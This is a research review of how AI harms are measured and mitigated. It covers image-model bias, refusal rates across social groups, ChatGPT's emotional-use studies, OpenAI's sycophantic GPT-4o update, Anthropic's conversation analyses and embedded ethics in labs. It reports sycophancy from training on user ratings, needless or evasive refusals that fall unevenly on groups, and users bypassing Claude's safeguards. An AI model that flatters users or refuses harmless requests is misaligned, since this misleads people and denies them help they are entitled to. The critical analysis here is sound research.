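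*Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark to measure both mistakes together. It calculates precision, the share of the groups shown that belong in the picture, and recall, the share of the groups that belong there that the model shows. If a model draws farmers only as men, its precision for gender is 1 and its recall is 0.5. If it draws popes as both men and women, its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. Most models tested had high precision and poor recall. The most successful remedy had a language model identify which characteristics a request left open and rewrite the request accordingly. With only 60 subjects, the benchmark is useful for comparing remedies but not for estimating how often a product would fail.

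Image generators still respond very differently to diversity instructions. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) tried the same kind of instructions on several models. The pictures from Google's Imagen 4 became much more varied, those from DALL·E 3 changed little, and Grok-2 often overcorrected, producing pictures that were uniform in a new way. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) asked Google's and OpenAI's current image models for "a person" and similar subjects in January 2026. In 3,200 images, more than 96% of the people looked white. Google's model produced more women than men, while OpenAI's produced more men. The images were generated through the developers' programming interfaces, so an app that rewrites its users' requests might give different results.

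### Who decides what is harmful

Each of these experiments needed somebody to define the harm, and the choice of who defines it affects the result. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a 2022 study of how annotators' beliefs affect their labels. Annotators with more racist views tended to see less toxicity in hostile language about Black people, and more in African American English. A majority vote doesn't solve this, because it can overrule the few annotators who belong to the group that a remark insults.

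In 2024, Laura Weidinger and colleagues published STAR, a method of red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its faults). Red teamers who choose their own attacks may all try the same few. STAR gives each of them specific instructions, such as which rule to make the model break and which social group to target. Members of the targeted group then help judge the conversations, and they were more sensitive to harm than outsiders. When raters disagree, another person considers their reasons. STAR describes a model's harms better, but it does not test whether a model trained on the results would behave better.

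In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained one model on rules they gathered from the American public and another on rules written by Anthropic. The model with the public's rules showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions, such as age and disability, and did about equally well in language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious subjects, it tended to reframe questions positively rather than refuse them. The two sets of rules differed in many ways, so the experiment can't show which rule reduced the bias, or whether public input reduced it more than careful drafting would have.

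*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) tested how the choice of raters and the method of combining their ratings affect a model. More than 1,000 people in the United States and Germany rated chatbots' answers, and models trained on the ratings of different social groups behaved differently. Keeping the raters' disagreements in the training data also reduced toxicity about 50% more than settling each case by majority vote.

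The wording of the question annotators are asked probably matters too. Stranisci and colleagues asked their two annotators what harm might follow from keeping a sentence and from removing it. The usual question is whether a sentence is toxic, which doesn't let annotators report the harm of removing it. But two linguistics students can't represent everyone a filter affects, and people who have suffered online abuse might well remove more.

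### Refusals that fall unevenly

A chatbot can fail a group by agreeing to insult it or by refusing its members' harmless requests. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested for the first problem with requests for harmful content about different groups. The models refused most often when the target was Jewish or Muslim, and often when the target was transgender. They refused less often, and so gave less protection, when the targets were men, heterosexual people or Americans.

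*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that models were weaker at resisting attacks on disabled people than attacks on prominent racial and religious groups. But prominence also led to needless refusals. When a user wrote "Judaism is my heritage and my identity", a small Llama model refused to respond in case its answer seemed discriminatory.

A single refusal rate for each group can't separate these problems. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. If a test contains 80 harmful and 20 harmless requests about Muslims, the model refuses 72 + 2 = 74 of them. If it contains 20 harmful and 80 harmless requests about Buddhists, the model refuses 18 + 8 = 26. The whole gap comes from the different mixes of harmful and harmless requests.

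*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) avoided this difficulty by giving models the same requests and changing only what the user's profile said. Google's Gemma 3 failed to do the task 1,743 times. Only 38 of these failures were plain refusals, and the rest were evasions, such as asking the user to supply the full prompt. Users whose profiles described them as Black received 630 of the evasions. An audit that searched for phrases like "I cannot" would have missed nearly all the evasions. The other model in the study, Qwen 3, refused nothing, so the problem is not inevitable.

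The group that fares worst depends on the model and the task. *VISTA* (2026) asked six models about people in photographs. Qwen2-VL refused to answer for 50.8% of Asian people, 36.6% of white people and 35.4% of Black people, while four of the other models hardly ever refused. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) found that a GPT model could refuse a request on one attempt and accept it on another. Auditors therefore need to repeat each request, or they may mistake random variation for discrimination.

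Most of this research compares finished models, so it shows that refusals are uneven but not which part of the training made them so. A developer could find out by training the same model with and without the refusal examples and comparing the results for each group, much as OpenAI did with its image filter.

### What to measure after a mitigation

The mitigations in these experiments usually improved the original measure. The filtered language models wrote fewer insults, and the filtered image model drew fewer explicit pictures. But the models got worse in ways that the original measure did not cover, such as handling a dialect less well or drawing fewer women. Researchers whose feedback loop kept only the original measure would consider the mitigation a success and stop working on it.

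No team can measure every side effect of a mitigation, but the people who described the original harm can suggest which ones to check. Suppose gay teenagers tell a company that other users are getting its chatbot to write insults about them, and the company adds a filter. Its engineers should count the insults again, count how often the chatbot now refuses to answer a harmless question about coming out to a parent, and ask the teenagers what else has changed.

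## Harms measured in live chatbots and the changes that followed

Comparing two versions of a model in a laboratory can't show what happens to someone who talks to a chatbot every evening for months. Companies that run chatbots are better placed to find out, because they hold their users' conversations and can change a model within days. The fullest public example concerns emotional harm from ChatGPT. Since early 2025, OpenAI has studied the problem, released an update it had to withdraw, consulted clinicians, retrained its model and measured the results. Meanwhile, users, families and state governments have sued the company.

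### Emotional use of ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies in early 2025. One of them, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used a language model to look for signs of emotion in more than three million conversations, so that nobody had to read them. The model first answered five broad questions about each conversation, such as whether it suggested loneliness or dependence. If the answer was yes, the model then answered more detailed questions, such as whether ChatGPT had called the user by a pet name.

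Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most triggered a typical detector of these signs in few or none of their conversations, while a handful triggered it in more than half. An average over all users would therefore hide the people most likely to be in trouble. Some people's conversations grew more emotional over the three months, but Phang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else in the users' lives was the cause.

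To get closer to causes, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 981 completed it. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person text, a professional-sounding voice or a more expressive voice, and personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic, which made nine groups of about 109 people. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages the rest of a person's life.

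On average, participants ended the trial slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Neither change is good evidence about ChatGPT's effects, because every group used it and something else, such as the holiday season, could have caused both. Among people who had used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, Fang and colleagues found that those with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those with text. The differences were small, about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale of dependence, and they disappeared with heavy use.

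Comparing people at equal lengths of use also weakens the randomisation. People using the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and people using text averaged 4.4. If an expressive voice harms people mainly by keeping them talking, comparing only people who talked for the same length of time removes that harm from the result.

The most important result for product design is that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers allowed for how they had started. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone whose marriage broke down in the second week might have both talked to ChatGPT more and felt lonelier as a result. A trial that asked half its participants to keep to a daily limit would help to show whether longer use causes the harm. The existing trial would also underestimate the harm if people dropped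 out because they felt uncomfortably attached to the chatbot.

### The sycophantic update

So OpenAI was already studying emotional reliance when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in late April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

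Part of the cause was probably a change in how OpenAI scored answers during training. Training makes a chatbot more likely to give high-scoring answers, and OpenAI had begun to include users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the score. In an invented example, a user plans to resign by insulting the boss in front of the whole office. The main part of the score gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the ratings count for 10% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 7.7 to 6.3. If they count for half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.5 to 6.5. OpenAI believes that the update weakened the main part of the score in this way, and that several changes that had looked good separately combined to cause the problem.

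Before launch, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. Its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of the launch process. A sycophantic model is most dangerous to users who mean no harm, but the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

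OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday its staff had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and they changed its standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Few of the earlier mitigations came nearly as fast, but this one was unusually easy because OpenAI still had the old model.

The changes to OpenAI's procedures matter more for a feedback loop. The company said it would test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to testers' impressions, and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when users liked the model. It also acknowledged that many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a main focus of its safety work. The episode therefore changed both the product and the company's account of the harm. OpenAI described what the model had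 done but not what happened to the people who used it that weekend. Some of the public evidence about individual users came from journalists. Kashmir Hill wrote an article about people sent "spiraling" by conversations with a chatbot. It prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which set out to compare the company's statements on sycophancy with its actions.

### Defining and counting distress

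In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025), OpenAI announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The company updated its default model, GPT-5, on 3 October and reported the results later that month.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a process much like the loop between studying a harm and mitigating it. The company maps possible harms, begins to measure them, asks outside experts to review its definitions, changes the model or the product, and measures again. For each kind of harm, it writes a detailed guide to what such conversations look like and how the model should respond. The work covered three areas:

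- Severe mental health symptoms, mainly psychosis and mania. OpenAI began with these because they are relatively common emergencies and tend to be very intense.
- Suicide and self-harm, including indirect signs that someone is thinking about them.
- Emotional reliance, which OpenAI defines as signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

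More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped OpenAI. Some wrote ideal responses or advised on the approach, and others rated the responses of different models. This largely passes the test of origin, since clinicians study and treat the harm, but OpenAI does not mention involving people who had been through such a crisis with ChatGPT. They might have noticed things a clinician would miss, such as how it feels when a chatbot that has been a friend for months suddenly recites a helpline number.

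| Area | Users showing signs in a given week | Fall in undesired responses in live traffic | Fall in undesired responses according to clinicians | Score on OpenAI's automated test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | About 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

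The percentages of users are small, but they represent many people. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* compared them with a user base of more than 800 million a week. At that size, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. The categories overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since some people in any population that large will be having a crisis.

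OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change these estimates substantially. For example, suppose that 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector finds 90% of them, or 630, and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else, or about 1,000 people. The estimated rate is then 0.16%, more than double the true one. If engineers halve the false alarms, the estimate falls to 0.11%, a drop of nearly a third, even though the users haven't changed. A company can correct for false alarms if it knows how common they are, but for events this rare it needs to know that very precisely.

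### What the improvements measure

OpenAI did not give the starting rate for the falls of 65% to 80% in live traffic. A 65% fall could be from 20 bad responses in every 100 to 7, or from 2 to 0.7. Outsiders therefore can't use these percentages to estimate how many people still receive a bad response.

The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found smaller improvements, of 39% to 52%. They compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other figures in the table are relative to the August version of GPT-5, so the results aren't strictly comparable. Still, the clinicians' figures depend least on OpenAI's automated graders, so they are probably the safest to quote.

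Clinicians agreed with one another about whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. How much better this is than chance depends on how many of the responses were bad. If half were bad, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, and the clinicians' Cohen's kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54, which is moderate agreement. If only a fifth were bad, people guessing in those proportions would agree 68% of the time, and kappa would be 0.09 to 0.28. Either way, many disputed responses have no clear right answer. When a model scores 92% on an automated test of such responses, it has mostly learned to match the standard OpenAI settled on.

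The largest gains, from 27% to 92% and from 50% to 97%, come from new tests. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built them around cases that its existing models handled badly. This makes the tests useful to engineers, but it also exaggerates progress. If two equally good models each fail a random 200 of 1,000 prompts, and a company builds a test from the 200 that the first model failed, the first model scores 0% and the second scores about 80%. OpenAI's selection can't have been that strict, since the old model did pass some of the tests, and the clinicians' ratings suggest that much of the improvement was real. But the jump in scores isn't a reliable measure of the change in ordinary use.

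OpenAI also reran its older tests, which can reveal side effects. The new model did better on most of them, including those for harassment and sexual content. It did slightly worse on extremism, and its share of wrong answers on a test of factual questions rose from 49% to 52%.

Even a perfect measurement of ChatGPT's responses would not show what users did afterwards. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he prefers it to real people, and the updated model encourages him to see his friends. He might phone his brother, or he might switch to a companion app that never mentions friends. OpenAI's figures would improve equally in both cases. In the earlier study, the company had linked some users' survey answers to the automated analysis of their conversations, so it could also ask volunteers the trial's questions about loneliness and dependence before and after a major update.

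### Later changes, an outside test and lawsuits

A conversation can be dangerous even if no single message in it is. The monitor in the invented companion chatbot could miss such conversations because it scored each message separately. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), OpenAI said it was developing tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. It also planned to let adults name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT could notify if the user seemed to need support.

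OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, describes a further step. ChatGPT now carries information from one conversation to another in "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. For example, if someone says on Monday that they want to die, an otherwise harmless-seeming question on Thursday may call for more care. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns. Its mental health experts helped decide when to create a note and how long the model should use it.

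In OpenAI's tests, safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the danger signs were spread over several conversations, they improved by 39% and 52% respectively. The company also checked whether ordinary conversations had got worse, and found that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the notes.

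These results are hard to combine with the earlier ones. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its models were more than 95% reliable in challenging long conversations about self-harm and suicide. A model that is already 95% reliable can't become 50% more reliable, so the 2026 tests must have been harder or used a different standard. OpenAI had warned that later measurements might not be comparable. Changing a test as engineers learn more is sensible, but if they also kept the old test, outsiders could see whether the model had improved over the whole period.

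OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, promising stronger protections and alerts to parents about dangerous chats. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews children's media, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Its assessment, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, rated the product an "unacceptable risk". ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual role-play, but some other protections failed or got worse. The testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, but no alert arrived.

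A dozen accounts are enough to show that the alerts can fail repeatedly when a teenager describes the danger explicitly, which is the easiest case, but too few to estimate how often they fail. A failed alert may also do more harm than no alert, because parents who trust it may stop checking for themselves.

Courts may eventually produce more evidence. In June 2026, a mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide, which she blames on ChatGPT's design, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe 13 complaints filed in two days in October, eight by state attorneys general. The states say that OpenAI falsely claimed its products were safe. They also cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company tried to increase use and build dependence. By 1 December,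 a court in San Francisco was handling 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

In February, OpenAI responded to the mental health cases in general by asking people to reserve judgement. It said that the cases are complex and that the first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. That is reasonable up to a point, since a complaint presents one side's account. On sycophancy, the states and OpenAI may disagree less about the facts than about intent. OpenAI acknowledges that it trained a model partly on what users liked and that this probably made it more sycophantic. The states treat sycophancy as a way to keep people using the product. Internal records could help show which account is closer to the truth, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand them over.

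Over 18 months, OpenAI changed its training, launch rules and product, so the case clearly passes the test of uptake. It also passes the test of return, because the company made emotional reliance part of its standard tests for future models and moved on to dangers that develop over time. The case is weakest on the check, because OpenAI measured its model's responses, mostly with its own tests, and has not reported whether fewer people came to harm.

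### Anthropic's studies of real conversations

Anthropic has studied conversations with its chatbot, Claude, using Clio, a system that analyses them without showing them to staff. A language model summarises the relevant features of each conversation, and software then groups similar summaries. Another model describes each group in general terms, leaving out details that could identify someone. Researchers might learn, for example, that many users ask for help with a difficult parent, without seeing what any of them wrote.

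Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Values in the Wild* to find out which values Claude expresses. They began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the roughly 308,000 that involved more than factual questions. Claude expressed 3,307 distinct values. Practical values were the largest of five categories, at about 31% of the total, and professionalism and clarity were among the most common individual values. Claude strongly supported the user's own values in 28% of these conversations and strongly resisted them in 3%. A few conversations contained values that Anthropic had tried to train out, such as dominance, probably because users had bypassed Claude's safeguards. The researchers suggested using such patterns to detect similar attempts. But knowing which values a chatbot expresses doesn't show whether it harms anyone. Whether it should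 support a parent's values, for example, depends on whether she wants to be more patient with her children or to punish them harder.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, came closer to measuring harm. They consider a person disempowered if the person's beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This definition draws on psychotherapy and moral philosophy, so it is a good example of an ethical account of harm that engineers can turn into a measure. Because a transcript seldom shows someone's deepest values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of disempowerment. They also looked for signs that it had occurred, such as a user who regretted sending a message that Claude had written.

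| What the chatbot may distort | A severe example | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | It confirms that the government is plotting against the user | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user says they trust only the chatbot's ethical guidance | None detected |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 0.018% |

The study covered 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe form was severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. In one pattern, Claude wrote dozens of romantic messages for a user, with emojis and advice on how many hours to wait before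 sending them.

Claude risked distorting users' beliefs more often by agreeing too readily with what they already believed than by making things up. Many of these conversations escalated as users treated each confirmation as proof. Users also gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to the average conversation. This supports OpenAI's explanation of its own failure, because training a model on such ratings rewards some of the conversations that are worst for people.

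Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale from none to severe, because a classifier that rated every severe case moderate would still meet it. The published margin of error for the 0.048% estimate is a few thousandths of a percentage point, but it covers only sampling error. Misclassification could move the figure much further. The true rate could also be higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

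The potential for disempowerment in user-rated conversations seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise was clearest after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released new models. The researchers don't attribute the rise to the models, since the mix of people who give feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more.

Both studies describe how Claude behaves rather than how Anthropic changed it. Sharma and colleagues say they published theirs to raise awareness and contribute to a discussion of better design. Anthropic may have used the results in training without saying so, but the published evidence doesn't show that either study's findings were used to change Claude. OpenAI's work went further in this respect, though Anthropic argues its account of the harm more carefully.

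### Reports of harm to children

Conversations rarely show what happened to a user afterwards, but news reports and court records sometimes do. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have. Most came from an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, and the rest from two other public databases. The incidents involve school security systems, social media and image generators as well as chatbots.

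The researchers gave each incident up to two harm codes, one for harm to the child and one for harm to society. They also coded the failure most directly involved. In Almendralejo, Spain, for instance, students used an app to turn ordinary photographs of girls at their school into fake nude images. The harm to the girls was sexualisation, the harm to society was the spread of toxic content, and the failure was malicious use. The girls had never used the app, so a safeguard that depends on recognising a young user could not have protected them.

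The largest group of harms to individual children concerned dignity and identity, with 475 incidents, of which 316 involved sexualisation. Psychological harm came next with 409. The failures were distributed as follows:

| Kind of failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, organisation and context, such as offering a product in an unsuitable setting | 779 | 58.5% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22.3% |
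| The model's own behaviour | 196 | 14.7% |
| Privacy and handling of data | 59 | 4.4% |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that tests of models miss the most common ways AI harms children. They argue that a model can pass every benchmark and still do severe harm once somebody turns it into a companion app. In one of their cases, a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot character. A test that judges one reply at a time might have found nothing wrong, because the danger came from the relationship as a whole.

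The argument is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it directly. They counted incidents but did not compare them with the benchmark scores of the models involved. Some of those models may have scored badly or never been tested. The counts also depend on how the researchers classified unclear cases. They put 146 incidents of over-reliance or misleadingly human-like design under deployment and context. If all of these counted as the model's own behaviour, that category would rise from 14.7% to 25.7%, and deployment would fall to 47.6% but remain the largest category.

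Agreement between two coders about failures was barely high enough for tentative conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues treat those results as provisional. They stress that their coding shows which harms and failures occurred together, not which failure caused which harm. Reporting is also uneven, since newspapers are likely to cover a fake nude image that spreads through a school but not a child who slowly stops seeing friends. The study can't show how common any harm is among children who use AI, because it doesn't count the children who came to no harm.

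Incident reports often describe what happened to a person, but not how many similar conversations ended well. Conversation records complement them by covering enormous numbers of conversations, although the records usually end when the user closes the app. To connect the two, a company would have to study what led up to a reported incident and then search for the same pattern in other conversations.

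### Companies that grade themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided what counts as harm, built the detectors and used their own models to classify conversations. This doesn't make the results dishonest. OpenAI reported that its earlier model scored only 27% on a mental health test, and Anthropic reported an apparent rise in a harm that its own product may cause. But a company's definitions affect which harms it looks for. Someone who lets a chatbot write every message to a girlfriend might count as disempowered under Anthropic's definition but fall outside all three of OpenAI's areas.

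The published figures also can't be used to decide which company's chatbot is safer, because OpenAI reports weekly shares of users and messages, while Anthropic reports shares of conversations. The unit makes a big difference. In OpenAI's data, signs of emotional attachment appear among 0.15% of users but in only 0.03% of messages. Agreeing on a shared definition and unit would take little work compared with developing the detectors.

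Outsiders can open test accounts, as Common Sense Media did, but they can't see how the product behaves with millions of real users. Companies have good reason not to hand over people's most private conversations. They could instead let outside researchers write their own definitions of harm, apply them inside a system like Clio, and publish the totals. The researchers would control what the company measures without reading anyone's messages.

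Companies also pay for or take part in much of the outside research. OpenAI staff were co-authors of the MIT trial, and two of the four researchers on Anthropic's study of disempowerment worked elsewhere. University of Washington's *UW Researchers Collaborate on AI Chatbot Safety* (2026) announces a study of safeguards for people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. Google is funding the study with a $100,000 gift and has attached no conditions to how the researchers use it, but they may still hope for another. The gift is also small for this kind of work, since paying 981 people $100 each to complete the MIT trial cost almost as much.

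In *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the law should require companies to test their products. It points out that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children, and that companies can quietly abandon voluntary commitments. The group proposes a legal duty to take reasonable precautions, with published test results. Such a duty would be most useful if it covered effects on users as well as the model's replies, since a company could otherwise comply by improving the same scores it already reports.

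The group's main example is Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots and faces claims that the chatbots contributed to several teenagers' suicides. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Disney has made an opening bid of $20 million for a licence to its technology. A buyer that gets the technology without the records of which conversations went wrong may have to rediscover the same harms.

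## Ethicists inside engineering organisations

A company that builds a chatbot could seat an ethicist next to its engineers. This should help at both weak handovers in the loop, because the engineers can ask what a description of harm means and the ethicist can see the results of a repair as they come in. Universities have tried similar arrangements since the 2000s, at first mostly outside AI. Researchers have since asked people in technology companies how well their companies' ethics efforts work.

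### Social scientists in the laboratory

Since 2003, American law has called for nanotechnology research to take account of social concerns, without explaining how a laboratory should do so. Erik Fisher, then a doctoral student at the University of Colorado, joined an engineering laboratory to find out. According to *nanotechnology and society*, a summary of the study, an "embedded humanist" worked with three graduate engineers for 12 weeks. The study examined how the engineers made decisions rather than starting from a list of social concerns.

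Stavrianakis describes the method in *From Anthropologist to Actant (and Back to Anthropology)*. The researcher and the engineer fill in a sheet of paper divided into four parts: the opportunity (something that needs a decision), the considerations that bear on it, the available alternatives and the outcome. In an example that Fisher often repeated, a doctoral student remarked that an experimental material was "messy". The laboratory's director had specified only that material. Over several weeks, the student and Fisher discussed what else mattered and what could replace the material. The student switched to one that was better for both the experiment and the environment, and the laboratory began a new line of research with it.

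The discussions clearly changed the engineering. But the cleaner material also worked better, so nobody had to choose between the experiment and the environment. The example is weak evidence of what an engineer would do if the cleaner material gave worse results.

Fisher's method became the basis of Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), a set of 20 laboratory studies funded by America's National Science Foundation. *What happens in the Lab* (Schuurbiers, 2011) reports on two of them, in Delft in the Netherlands and Tempe in Arizona. Schuurbiers worked with four doctoral students in molecular biology for 12 weeks, spending 8 to 12 hours a week in the laboratory. Four other students served as controls and were interviewed only at the beginning and end.

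Some practices changed. Schuurbiers noticed that students wore two pairs of gloves to keep a toxic chemical off their skin, then opened cupboards without taking off the outer pair. Mentioning this at a laboratory meeting started an argument about safety rules, and within days several people had begun wearing their lab coats again. One student found a calculation error while preparing to explain the work, but gave equal credit to an upcoming meeting with colleagues.

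Discussions of wider questions had less visible results. One student had chosen to insert a mouse gene into a microbe rather than a human one, partly from unease about putting "a piece of human" in a micro-organism. Schuurbiers helped the student examine that unease, but the choice stayed the same. Schuurbiers says such discussions were valuable more for the reflection itself than for any observable change. The changes that did occur mostly protected the scientists or their experiments, so they are weak evidence that a placement would reduce harm to people outside the laboratory.

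Stavrianakis, who used Fisher's method in a Swiss laboratory, thinks this limit is built into the method. It helps scientists consider more things when they pursue their own goals, but it leaves the social scientist no room to question those goals. A scientist called Sven asked why other researchers had made a glowing pig, then answered that they did it because they could and because it was fun. When asked whether his own work needed any further justification, he said it didn't and left the table.

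Stavrianakis holds that a worthwhile collaboration lets two people identify a problem neither could have identified alone. The engineer and youth counsellor at the invented chatbot company met that standard when they worked out why "jk, I'm fine" should not end crisis mode. The laboratory studies contain few examples of this.

### The failed partnership at SynBERC

Synthetic biologists design DNA to give organisms new functions, such as producing fuel. The National Science Foundation granted about $23.3 million to the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC), led by the University of California, Berkeley, and required the centre to study the ethical, social and security aspects of its work. The anthropologist Paul Rabinow led this study from 2006 and called it Human Practices.

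Rabinow resigned in July 2011, and three of his doctoral students also left. A *New York Times* article, republished by GMWatch as *Lab fight raises U.S. security issues* (2011), gives both sides. Rabinow said he had outlined practical ways to improve security and that the biologists had largely ignored them. Jay Keasling, the centre's director, said Rabinow had failed to communicate his plans or carry them out. The foundation had already found in March 2010 that some of the security research was "primarily observational" and called for a change of leadership. The bioengineer Drew Endy took over six months later.

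The two sides disagreed about what Rabinow's job was. Companies in the partnership wanted advice on what to tell the public after an accident, and the centre's administrator complained that Rabinow never wrote a handbook its scientists could understand. Rabinow replied that his work was not hard to understand and that a communication plan was not his responsibility. The administrator thought the biologists had been waiting for Rabinow to lead while he waited for them to show more enthusiasm. That seems a plausible explanation of why the proposal failed even though both sides say they wanted it.

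Rabinow aimed for much more than a handbook. He and Gaymon Bennett wanted ethics to cover the whole conduct of the research, including dignity, friendship and justice among the people doing it, according to Balmer and Bulpin's review of the pair's book about the experiment. Others at the centre expected ethicists to study the consequences of the science, which was a more familiar arrangement. Sharp (2012) notes in *Synthetic Collaborations and Experimental Human Science* that Rabinow and Bennett met with dismissal and sometimes hostility. Some synthetic biologists found their book deliberately obscure.

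*Flourishing and Discordance*, Stavrianakis's dissertation comparing SynBERC with STIR, describes a double bind in which funders and scientists asked for a change in how biology deals with ethics while also undermining that change. This may be right, but Stavrianakis was one of the students who resigned, and the administrator's complaint about the handbook has a simpler explanation, which is that nobody had settled what the anthropologists should deliver.

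Balmer and Bulpin report that the failure also made later partnerships harder for others to negotiate, because Rabinow's name became shorthand for scientists' worries about working with social scientists. Still, such arrangements can last. The Center for Neurotechnology kept an ethics team in its research for ten years, according to *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design*, although a team can last that long without having much influence.

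### Embedded ethics in medical AI

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have placed ethicists and social scientists in seven health projects since 2019, most of them involving AI. The work follows a proposal called *embedded ethics*, under which ethicists and developers should meet regularly and deal with problems as they arise. *Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. Unlike the SynBERC partners, the Munich teams are supposed to agree on the ethicist's role at the start.

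Some of the resulting changes were concrete:

- One team built software to advise on moral dilemmas in hospitals. After looking for missing variables, it included patients' likely quality of life after treatment as well as how much longer they might live.
- Another team tested software that looks for abnormalities in chest X-rays. The difference in performance between men and women was larger among old patients than young ones, which left old women at a particular disadvantage.
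- A dermatology and radiology team published a model card, a short document on a model's intended uses and limits, so that later developers could see how it performed for different groups.
- Nursing students suggested ways of setting up care robots that the engineers had not considered.

The hospital software is the clearest case of engineering work using ethical analysis, because the analysis determined what information the model received. The X-ray test shows why an ethicist and an engineer might choose subgroups together. Suppose a model misses 10% of abnormalities in young men, 11% in young women, 12% in old men and 21% in old women. If the four groups are equally large, it misses 11% in men and 16% in women. An engineer who compared only men with women would not know that nearly the whole gap came from old women.

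Willem and colleagues do not report that anyone repaired the X-ray model and retested it, or that any of the changes helped patients. They also designed the approach they describe and did much of the embedded work, so it would be useful to ask the engineers whether they would have made the same changes anyway.

Working closely on a project can also narrow the questions an ethicist asks. *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care*, from another project with embedded ethicists, notes that fundamental questions, such as the growing influence of large technology companies on health care, may go undiscussed. An ethicist who attends every meeting about a cancer tool may improve its consent form without asking who should own the tool.

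### Interviews with people in technology companies

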